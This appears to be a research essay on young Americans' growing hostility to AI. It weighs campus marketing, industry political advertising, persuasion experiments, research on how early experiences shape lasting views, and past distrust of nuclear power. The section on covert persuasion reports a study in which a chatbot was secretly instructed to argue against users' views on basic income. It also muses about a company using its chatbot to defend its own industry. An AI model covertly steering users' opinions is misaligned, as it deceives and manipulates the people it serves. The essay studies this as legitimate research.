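School access is also a poor measure of marketing, because a school may only have stopped blocking ChatGPT's website. Just 28% of pupils said their school provided AI tools for schoolwork. Meanwhile, the share of pupils whose school had rules about AI rose from 51% to 74%, and among pupils whose school had a policy, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Young people were also hearing more about AI and jobs outside school.

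Access may still have had an effect, because pupils who gained it might have lost even more enthusiasm without it. Comparing them with pupils who did not gain access would help, but schools do not provide AI at random. In Gallup's survey, pupils from lower-income households were the most likely to say that their school provided AI tools, and family income could also influence their opinions of AI.

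### How a campus trial could settle it

Random selection would solve this problem. In August 2026 OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 people, for free researcher accounts, and announced that it would fill the first 10,000 places by lottery (OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026)). Because the winners and losers of a lottery differ on average only in luck, a survey of both groups a few months later could measure how free access changed their opinions. However, few researchers who loathe ChatGPT will probably have applied.

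A trial on students should randomise whole campuses, because an ambassador's friends talk to other students on the same campus. Suppose 120 colleges without an ambassador scheme agree to take part. Students at 40 of them receive an email offering a free subscription, students at another 40 get the same email and paid ambassadors, and the last 40 colleges get neither for a year. Researchers with no ties to the company interview the same students before the campaign, after three months and after a year.

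The researchers would need to measure use, preference and opinion separately. Students' device records, shared with their consent, could show how often they use each company's chatbot. The researchers could measure preference by letting students choose between two rival subscriptions of equal value, and opinion by asking Gallup's question about anger and whether AI does more harm than good.

The number of students depends on the smallest effect worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups when a share p starts out angry, each group needs

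n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 31% of students are angry about AI, a trial needs about 1,340 students per group to detect a difference of five points. Students at the same college tend to resemble one another, so each extra interview there adds less information. If 100 students answer per campus and 2% of the variation in anger lies between campuses, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. Each group would then need about 4,000 students, or 40 campuses. Microsoft's ambassador network already covers more than 100 campuses, so a trial on this scale is realistic.

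If anger rose from 31% to 36% in all three groups, the campaign would not be the cause. If it rose to 42% at the colleges with ambassadors and 36% at the rest, the ambassadors would have added six points. The researchers would have to count everyone at each college, including students who ignored the offer, because those who accept it probably already like AI more.

Small variations could also test the psychological theories. Half the ambassadors could wear a badge stating their pay. Half the emails could say that every student needs AI, while the others say that students are free to ignore the offer. If the badges reduced liking, that would indicate that recognizing the selling purpose matters. If the insistent emails reduced it, that would indicate that reactance matters. The interviews after a year should take place once the free subscriptions have ended, because students who were grateful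 for the gift may feel differently when they have to pay.

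## Advertising and persuasion experiments: how far and how long messages move opinion

While AI companies courted students, some of their investors and executives paid for advertising aimed at the whole American public. Most of the money went into political spending. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

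Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads. Its opening campaign asked Congress for one national AI policy, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). By May 2026 the two groups were also trying to persuade voters of AI's economic benefits, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). That month the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accused Build American AI of paying TikTok and Instagram influencers to repeat its arguments to left-of-centre audiences without disclosing the payment. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the industry, but its accusation rests on reporting by WIRED. In August, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and began promoting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios'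 *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It argued that America could lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment.

The clearest public result of this advertising is a mailing list. By early March 2026, Build American AI had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on online advertisements asking people to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views, and the group claimed at least 500,000 supporters. That is about a dollar per supporter, and one supporter for every 20 to 24 views. But people who signed up probably agreed with the message already, so the list is poor evidence that the advertisements changed anyone's mind.

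These advertisements also reached few people. Even if all 12 million views had come from different adults, they would have covered less than 5% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. If hostility to AI had fallen by three percentage points among those viewers, it would have fallen by about 0.13 points nationally. But Build American AI could afford many more views. At the same price of five cents a view, $50 million would buy a billion, or nearly four per adult. The effect of a campaign that size would depend less on reach than on how much each view changes opinion and how long the change lasts.

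### What the midterm elections can show

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards. Its most expensive fight with a rival network, Leading the Future, was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending may have helped decide who won without making voters like AI any more.

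Committees linked to Leading the Future also spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in November to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

He may be right, but the results don't prove it, since nobody knows how the votes would have gone without the advertising. The industry also avoided the hardest tests of its advertising. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from official records that, by late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

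Voters were also hearing the opposite message. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies attacked technology companies in paid advertising, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group, which wants such attacks to succeed, presents the number of attacks as proof that they work. It is right that campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it.

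People seem to doubt optimistic messages. When the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested a "techno-optimistic" script in August, respondents disbelieved many of its claims about health improvements. But people's comments on a script are a weak guide to whether it would change their opinions, so researchers prefer randomised experiments.

### Small effects that fade within days

In 2016 the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on advertisements from that year's American presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial, then asked them about the candidates. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.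 Attacks worked about as well as praise, and the effects varied little with the sponsor or the viewer's party.

Most Americans already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which probably kept the effects small. Young adults' views of AI may be nearly as firm, since only 8% of them told Pew they were unsure what AI would do to society. An advertisement can change opinions more when the product is unknown.

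Coppock and his colleagues measured opinion immediately after people watched, so their results can't show how long the effects last. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw tracked opinion over time in Texas in 2006, when Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let them choose at random when and how heavily his television advertisements ran in 18 of the state's 20 media markets. At the heaviest level, the average viewer would see the advertisement about ten times in a week. Daily telephone polls showed that advertising at this level raised Perry's support by about five points during the week it ran, but little or nothing of that gain remained a week later.

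A pollster who interviewed Texans only in the first week would have found that the advertising had a large effect, but would have found no effect after waiting two weeks. Any before-and-after poll that an AI company commissions to show that its advertising works could have the same problem.

### Why some conversations last longer

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found a much more durable effect in a Miami experiment published in 2016. Canvassers visited 501 voters and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about recycling or about prejudice against transgender people. In the conversations about prejudice, they asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Voters who had this conversation felt warmer towards transgender people than those who talked about recycling, and the difference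 was still there three months later. It was larger than the average rise in Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012.

The length of the conversation alone cannot explain this. In a later experiment on immigration, Kalla and Broockman compared conversations that contained only arguments with otherwise identical ones in which canvassers and voters also exchanged personal stories without judging each other. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, while the conversations with stories reduced hostility to immigrants for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so it allows comparison between surveys that use different scales.)

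Chatbot experiments suggest that arguments can also have some lasting effect, if there are enough of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. The conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute chatbots' advantage over champion debaters mainly to how much information they can supply quickly.

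Three differences between a conversation and a 30-second commercial could explain why the effects of some conversations last. In a conversation, people have to think of their own reasons or memories, and psychologists have long argued that opinions formed with effort last longer. People can also raise the objection that bothers them. And on a subject like transgender rights in 2015, few of them will have heard a counterargument the next day, whereas a candidate's opponents reply at once. The experiments differed too much in subject and method to show how much each difference matters. But AI in 2026 resembles an election campaign in that any favourable message has to compete with constant unfavourable news.

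### Messages about AI itself

Fewer experiments have tried to change opinions of AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed 10,800 people across the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about nearer problems such as bias or misinformation. It therefore seems easier to add a new worry about AI than to displace an old one, which is discouraging for a company that hopes talk of medical breakthroughs will distract people from worries about jobs.

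In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts about AI affect opinion in a survey of 2,440 American adults. They told some participants that human-level AI would arrive soon and others that it was decades away. Reading a forecast made people slightly more anxious about losing work to AI but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining. A single prediction from an executive therefore probably has little effect on a listener, but the experiment did not test the effect of hearing such predictions every week for a year, as a student might.

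A talk at Harvard seems to have moved its audience further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability that AI, if developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. Those people chose to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk, so the rise is weak evidence of how the public would respond. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. If that holds generally, young adults should be harder to persuade than their grandparents, who have heard much less about chatbots.

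There is little direct evidence on how such effects vary with age. Coppock argues from many experiments on other subjects that different kinds of people usually respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. If he is right, young adults would react to a message about AI roughly as other people do. Nothing in these studies suggests they are unusually easy to persuade.

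### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Perhaps the cheapest way for an AI company to influence opinion would be through the chatbot itself, which young people already consult about homework and careers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works on another subject. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

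- One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- Another used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7. A more precise index of three questions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and the index by 0.36 standard deviations.

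Covert persuasion achieved little partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. After five weeks, when only a third had seen one, the researchers had to add economics news and suggested topics to the site. But rarity explains only a small part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. Even among people who received the covert argument, the effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The median length of the passages about basic income was 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

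The contrast between 1 and 21 points is also partly due to timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effect in the British experiment did, about 8 of the 21 points would remain after a month. That is still far more than one point, but people seldom volunteer for such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that, for much the same reason, the impressive results of laboratory studies have yet to show up in everyday life.

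### Would it work on opinions of AI?

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because most Americans have not thought hard about it. They expect smaller effects on more contested subjects, and AI has become one. Young people also base their opinions of AI partly on experience, such as seeing a classmate cheat or getting no reply to a job application, and a chatbot can't easily argue them out of opinions formed that way.

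People may also distrust the messenger. AI developers have some stake in basic income, one proposed response to unemployment caused by AI, but a chatbot that praises AI promotes its maker's business much more directly. Even the restrained covert version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that used its product to defend its industry could expect more suspicion, especially from people who dislike feeling pushed.

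Chatbots cannot reach the members of Gen Z who never use AI, and this group is the most likely to be angry at AI.

Some differences point the other way. Conversations about work, study and technology offer more natural openings to discuss AI than to discuss basic income, so a chatbot could raise the subject more often. A smaller experiment by the same researchers also suggests that opinions of a familiar technology can shift. During the settling-in period, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave a random half of them a favourable account and the other half a balanced one. The favourable version improved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. Because social media, like AI, has a poor reputation, this experiment is the closest guide to what a pro-AI chatbot might achieve. But it required people to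 hold a conversation about the subject, which an advertisement does not.

### A fading message against a rising trend

Even a successful advertisement has to outrun events. Suppose that 40% of young adults are hostile to AI, and that the share is rising by 8 points a year, or about 0.15 points a week. (Concern among adults under 30 has risen at roughly that pace since 2024.) An advertisement that every young adult sees lowers the share by 3 points, and half of its remaining effect disappears each week. After t weeks, the effect is therefore

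3 × (1/2)ᵗ points

All these figures are invented, and they overstate what an advertiser could achieve. No advertiser reaches everyone, and 3 points is several times the average effect that Coppock and his colleagues found on voting intentions. The table shows the hostile share with no advertising, with one broadcast at the start, and with weekly broadcasts (measured just after each one).

| Week | No advertising | One broadcast | A broadcast every week |
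|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 1 | 40.2% | 38.7% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 40.3% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 40.4% | 34.8% |
| 26 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| 52 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |

If the advertisement is broadcast once, hostility returns to 40% in less than three weeks. It then keeps rising with the trend, and by the end of the year the advertisement's effect is too small for any survey to detect.

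Weekly broadcasts do better because each one adds to what is left of the earlier ones' effects. Their combined effect approaches 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 points just after each broadcast and falls to 3 just before the next. It cannot grow beyond that, but the upward trend in hostility continues, so after 39 weeks hostility is back to 40% even at its weekly low point. If the campaign stops after a year, the hostile share climbs from 42% to about 48% within a month. A pollster who compared those two months might mistake the end of the advertisements for a sudden backlash.

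A more durable message would not help much. Suppose that instead of seeing the advertisement, everyone has a conversation with the same initial effect of 3 points, and that 40% of the effect never fades. The lasting gain is 1.2 points, which the trend cancels in about eight weeks. To offset the trend for longer, companies would have to repeat the conversation with millions of people or find something that slows the trend.

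If young people were angry only because of frightening forecasts and the news, their anger should subside once those messages stopped, much as support for Perry fell back when his advertisements ended. The hostility would then be mostly a period effect. The upward trend has continued for two years, so either the messages keep coming or something more lasting is at work, such as an unsuccessful search for a first job. Experiments on messages cannot show how long the effects of a year-long job search last, because that experience is very different from a week of television advertising.

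## Recessions and early adulthood: do views formed young last?

Researchers have studied whether experiences such as a long job search permanently change people's opinions, both by interviewing the same people repeatedly and by examining generations that came of age in hard economic times. Their work covers politics, welfare and investment, but not attitudes to a technology.

There are four main accounts of how open people are to changing their minds at different ages. Political scientists long thought that basic loyalties, such as support for a party, form in childhood under parents' influence. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people form their attitudes mainly between about 18 and 25, and those attitudes then harden. The increasing persistence hypothesis holds that people gradually become more set in their views as they lose energy and gain friends who agree with them.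 According to the lifelong openness hypothesis, people keep adjusting their views to their circumstances at every age.

| Account | What it predicts for people who were 20 and hostile to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Persistence from childhood | Hostility lasts only where it fits loyalties they already had, such as distrust of big business |
| Impressionable years | Views can still move until about 2031, then mostly stay where they are |
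| Increasing persistence | Views can change a good deal in their thirties, but less in their fifties |
| Lifelong openness | Views at 40 depend on what AI is doing in 2046 |

Even if the impressionable years hypothesis is right, today's anger may not last. On that hypothesis, views settle at around 25, so a 20-year-old has five more years in which her anger could fade.

### Testing the impressionable years

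Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested the second account against the third in 1989. They used two panels from the National Election Studies, a series of American political surveys. One consisted of 1,132 adults interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the other of 1,320 interviewed in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Krosnick and Alwin divided the respondents into age groups (18 to 25, 26 to 33 and so on) and measured how much each group's political attitudes changed.

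A third interview helps distinguish careless answers from real changes of mind. Suppose the correlation between people's answers is 0.64 from the first interview to the second, and again from the second to the third. If nobody has changed their mind and the answers are just noisy, the correlation between the first and third interviews will also be 0.64. If the answers are accurate and opinions are drifting at random, it will be about 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41. The Annenberg panel on AI found a correlation of 0.64 but had only two interviews, so we can't tell which case applies.

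Krosnick and Alwin found that attitudes changed most among people aged 18 to 25 and became much more stable immediately afterwards. The oldest respondents also gave inconsistent answers, but this was due to random measurement error rather than changes in their attitudes.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) list several weaknesses of the test in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, a review of research on how recessions, wars and other large events influence opinion. The age groups were small. Krosnick and Alwin did not adjust for other differences between the groups, and could not tell whether the young changed more because of their age or because of when they were born. The surveys also left out everyone under 18, so they could not show whether attitudes change even more easily in adolescence.

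Later research mostly agrees that young adults are more open to change, but does not agree that their views harden at 25. Young people's views might change more only because more happens to them, as they leave home and start work. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this using the Watergate scandal, which young and old Americans experienced at the same time. It finds that young adults still responded more, as the impressionable years hypothesis predicts.

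On other subjects the change with age is more gradual. Americans' attitudes to homosexuality, for example, become steadily more stable with age. Researchers who re-interviewed the American high-school class of 1965 for decades found that its members became more conservative, particularly between 1973 and 1982, when they were about 26 to 35. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (2009), Eaton, Visser and colleagues argue that resistance to change peaks in middle age, partly because people then hold more powerful positions, and weakens again later.

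AI is also a newer subject than party politics, so older people may have had less time to settle their views on it. Concern has recently fallen among Americans aged 50 to 64, which suggests that it is not rare for people of that age to change their minds about AI.

### Growing up in a recession

The best-known study of recessions and political views also shows the risk of relying on a single result. *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2009) uses the General Social Survey, which began surveying Americans in 1972 and records the region where each person lived at 16. The study counts someone as having lived through a recession if real income per head in that region fell by more than 3.4% in at least one year when the person was 18 to 25. Only a tenth of the yearly changes in regional income since 1929 were that bad.

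Comparing regions makes it possible to separate the effect of early experience from the effects of age and period. Americans born in 1938 went through such a recession if they grew up in New England, but not if they grew up on the Pacific coast. When both groups answered the survey in 1980, they were the same age and had lived through the same national events.

New Englanders might differ from Californians anyway, so the comparison also has to include people born in other years. To use invented numbers, suppose that 40% of New Englanders born in 1938 want more help for the poor, compared with 45% of people the same age from the Pacific coast. Suppose the figures are 44% and 46% among people born in a year that meant neither region had a recession during their early adulthood. The estimated effect of the recession is then (40 − 45) − (44 − 46) = −3 percentage points. The economists used a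 statistical model to make many such comparisons at once and to adjust for income, education and other characteristics.

Other regional changes, such as a rise in crime or a school reform, could produce the same pattern as a recession, so Giuliano and Spilimbergo also adjusted for crime, inequality and education policy. People who moved between 16 and 25 would make the result less clear, but the result was similar among those who still lived in the same region.

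They originally concluded that a recession in early adulthood permanently moved people to the left, making them favour more redistribution from rich to poor. The Review of Economic Studies published the work in 2014 and retracted it in January 2023. In its retraction notice, the journal cited a probable coding error and said the original code and data no longer exist.

Giuliano and Spilimbergo redid the analysis with more years and countries, and the result reversed. People who had lived through a recession when young were more likely to vote for right-leaning parties and less supportive of redistribution. They report that the effect on political preferences was 50% larger than that of being unemployed, and that the preferences were stable after early adulthood.

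Two other economists, Bietenbeck and Thiemann, had meanwhile repeated the original study in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession on attitudes towards redistribution* (2023). On questions directly about redistribution, they also found that people who lived through a recession when young wanted more of it, both in the same two surveys and in a third. Their results on other questions were less clear. The two teams therefore disagree about whether a recession makes young people want more or less redistribution, so neither answer is settled.

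Giuliano and Spilimbergo review two studies that support their claim that early experience has lasting effects. In one, Carreri and Teso found that members of the US Congress who had lived through a recession in early adulthood took positions on redistribution that were about 0.15 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move a member from the middle of Congress to the right of about 56% of it. Most people reach Congress long after 25, so the effect must have lasted for many years. It did not extend to issues unrelated to redistribution.

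The other study covers a financial crisis in the kibbutzim, Israel's collective communities, between 1989 and 1996. Members of the worst-hit communities moved to the right in national elections. At first all age groups shifted about equally, but the shift lasted only among younger members. If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, a shock that made everyone more hostile would still be detectable decades later among people who were young at the time.

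The largest recent test did not find that economic conditions in early adulthood affect views more than later ones. Titelman and Prieto (2026), in *The cumulative effects of economic growth on political and economic attitudes*, combined nearly 700,000 survey responses from 18 Latin American countries with each country's growth record. They counted the unusually good and bad years each person had lived through and compared the effects of those before age 25 with the effects of later ones. On a left–right scale from 0 to 10, a good year before 25 moved people 0.043 points to the right, and one between 25 and 50 moved them 0.095 points. Bad years had no clear effect at either age. A second dataset covering 104 countries gave similar results for good years.

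The difference between 0.043 and 0.095 is small enough to be due to chance, so the study does not show that early experience matters less. It also tested age differences only for left–right position, which may be a poor measure of how people react to hardship. People were about four percentage points more likely to say that powerful groups ran the country for their own benefit for each bad year they had lived through. That belief is closer than left–right position to young Americans' distrust of AI companies, but Titelman and Prieto did not check whether bad years in youth had the strongest effect on it.

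### Investors who remember bad markets

In *Depression Babies* (2009), Malmendier and Nagel asked whether people who have lived through poor stock markets avoid shares later. They used American household surveys going back to the 1960s and calculated the average stock return each person had experienced since birth, giving recent years more weight.

Malmendier and Nagel could adjust for age and year and still compare people with different lifetime experiences because markets rise and fall irregularly. Young people held relatively few shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, but relatively many in the late 1990s, after a long boom. If youth itself made people cautious, both groups should have been cautious. An event that affected all ages equally would not have changed the gap between young and old.

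Giuliano and Spilimbergo find that people at the 90th percentile of experienced stock returns are about 10 percentage points more likely to own shares than people at the 10th percentile, and about 10 points more likely to be willing to take financial risks.

Under the simplest version of the weighting, a year's importance rises in a straight line from zero at birth to its highest value last year. For a person now aged A, the weight on the year when he or she was aged a is

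weight = 2a / (A × (A − 1))

| Age now | Weight on last year | Weight on the year when the person was 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| 60 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

A crash affects a 21-year-old nearly three times as strongly as a 60-year-old, because the younger person has lived through fewer other years. The effect fades with age but does not quite disappear. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, by contrast, a view formed at 20 should be about as strong at 60 as at 30.

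The straight line is an assumption, and extreme events or particular ages may matter more than it implies. The effect also does not appear everywhere. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that lifetime economic growth predicted share ownership among people raised in West Germany, but not among those raised in the communist East. What people learn about markets when young may affect what they later conclude from a crash.

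Malmendier and Nagel also found that poor returns on stocks or bonds put people off only the type of investment that had done badly. People seem to have become pessimistic about that type of investment rather than afraid of risk in general.

### From recessions to AI

Learning from experience does not obviously shape young people's views of AI more than older people's. Chatbots became widely available only in late 2022, so a 60-year-old has had no more years of experience with them than a 20-year-old. A 22-year-old who has known only a bad job market, however, has no better years to compare it with. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect lasting pessimism about work than lasting hostility to AI.

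Young Americans in 2026 have also not been through a recession of the kind these studies measure. They have faced weak entry-level hiring, which may have a weaker lasting effect on their views than a collapse in regional income.

If a poor start affects opinion mainly through people's own finances, the effect could fade as their careers recover. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andreas Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss disappeared within about ten years. A 2026 graduate who recovered at that speed would catch up by her early thirties.

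The closest parallel to fear of AI may be hostility to immigrants, whom people can also see as rivals for jobs. Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe a study by Cotofan and colleagues, which found that Americans whose regions had lower incomes during their impressionable years were less open to immigrants later in life. The effect was modest for ordinary downturns. The reported estimate implies that a 10% lower regional income raises anti-immigrant feeling by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

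Hard times can also damage trust in the institutions people blame for them. In the United States between 1972 and 2010, a five-point rise in unemployment went with a 13.5-point fall in the share of people expressing confidence in banks, but only a 4.5-point fall for major companies. That confidence rose again when unemployment fell, so some of the distrust was temporary. Distrust of AI companies may likewise ease if hiring recovers.

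### Four conditions for a lasting attitude

Research on memory, generations and friendship suggests that an attitude is more likely to last if people feel strongly about it, base it on personal experience, share it with their friends and connect it to their political identity. Nobody has tested these four conditions together for attitudes to AI, but surveys give some idea of how far young Americans meet each one.

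Only a minority clearly meet the first condition. Emotionally powerful experiences are easier to remember, but fewer than a third of Gen Z say AI makes them angry, and many of those who condemn it may do so without much feeling. A survey answer also doesn't show how strong the anger is, since someone briefly annoyed by fake videos and someone who has abandoned a career in illustration can both agree that AI makes them angry.

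Personal experience matters because, as the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued, people retain what they learn in real situations. He placed the formative period between about 17 and 25. When Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked 1,140 Americans in 1985 to name important events of the past 50 years, those who named the Second World War had disproportionately been 16 to 24 at the time, and those who named Vietnam 15 to 27. However, people can remember an event without keeping the opinion they formed about it.

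Young people have plenty of direct experience of AI, but much of it is useful or mixed. Few have lost a job to AI, and those who struggle to find one can rarely tell whether AI is to blame. Since bad stock returns did not make people avoid bonds, a bad job market may not turn people against AI for long unless they keep believing that AI caused it.

The classic evidence that friends help views last comes from Bennington College in Vermont, where Theodore Newcomb studied students in the 1930s. Many came from conservative families and became more liberal at college. When Newcomb and his colleagues traced most of them about 25 years later, they were still notably liberal, especially those whose husbands and friends shared their views. Some young opponents of AI have partners or friends who agree with them, but most will probably keep meeting people who find it useful.

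The link to political identity is so far the weakest. Young Democrats are more pessimistic than young Republicans about what AI will do to their opportunities, but the worry is common in both parties, and politicians in both have taken money from the industry or campaigned against it. This broad agreement helps hostility spread, but it also lets a young person come to like AI without feeling disloyal to a party. If one party made opposition to AI part of what it stands for, its supporters might have a reason to stay hostile even after their own experience of AI had improved.

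## Nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media: did earlier distrust last?

Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and social media have all faced widespread distrust. Pollsters were asking Americans about nuclear power by the 1960s and Europeans about GM food by the 1990s, and they have asked American teenagers about the effects of social media since 2018. These polls show what can happen to distrust of a particular technology more directly than research on recessions does.

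### Three nuclear accidents

Some Americans feared nuclear power well before the accident at Three Mile Island. In a 1964 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 45% expected it to benefit mankind and 28% thought it would be a curse. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident frightened people across the country.

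Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, one point just after it, and 19 points by August. Opponents moved ahead in the autumn, around the time a government commission reported on the accident. By January 1980, nine months after the accident, supporters led again by 12 points, having regained a little under half of the lead they had lost.

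Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, found that men's support for nuclear power was almost back to its old level within two years, while women's was not. Women had been less certain of their opinions beforehand, and the researchers suggest, without data to test it, that uncertain people may react more strongly to bad news.

The longest record of opinion is on having a nuclear plant nearby. The first three rows below come from Gallup polls that asked about a plant within five miles. The other rows come from a later question about a plant "in your area", which Gallup (2026) repeated in March. The last column leaves out people with no opinion, who were much more common in 1976.

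| Year | Against a local nuclear plant | Against, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 45% | 52% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 60% | 65% |
| June 1986, after Chernobyl | 73% | 76% |
| 2001 | 63% | 65% |
| 2007 | 59% | 60% |
| 2026 | 53% | 54% |

Opposition seems to have returned to about its 1976 level, but that took up to 50 years. The comparison is rough because the wording changed.

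Three Mile Island caused less of the early rise in opposition than the table suggests. In October 1978, five months before the accident, Harris found that 56% opposed a plant within five miles and 35% favoured one. Excluding people with no opinion, 62% were opposed. Most of the increase between 1976 and 1979 had therefore happened before the accident.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and local opposition in the United States reached its highest recorded level two months later. Support for nuclear power in general dipped only slightly and by the autumn was higher than before the accident, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Bisconti polls for the nuclear industry, which has an interest in that finding. Support later fell from 55% in 1989 to 45% in 1999 without another accident on that scale, according to the Los Angeles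 Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999).

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Two weeks later most Americans still considered nuclear plants safe, according to Gallup (2019). But a long-running survey series described by Innovation News Network found that support for new American reactors fell below 50% after the accident and stayed there for nearly a decade. Gallup's own measure of support did not reach its low until 2016, and Gallup thinks this was because cheap oil and gas made nuclear power seem unnecessary. The accident and cheap fuel could both have reduced support, since people may tolerate a risk only while they think they need what comes with it.

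### Were people who were young in 1979 more opposed for life?

Americans who were 18 to 25 at the time of the Three Mile Island accident were about 64 to 71 in 2025. In most surveys, people of that age are unusually supportive of nuclear power, which suggests that the accident did not turn them against it for life. ecoAmerica's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear as Americans Push for Clean Energy Solutions* (2025) put support at 65% among people over 65, compared with 58% among all adults. A year earlier, ecoAmerica (2024) found 71% support among people 65 and over and 39% among those aged 18 to 24.

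Those surveys used an online panel of about 1,000 people, so the figures for single age groups are rough. Party may explain part of the age gap, because older Americans are more often Republican and Republicans like nuclear power more. But Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found a gap among Republicans too, with 75% of those aged 65 and over supporting expansion, compared with 61% of those under 30.

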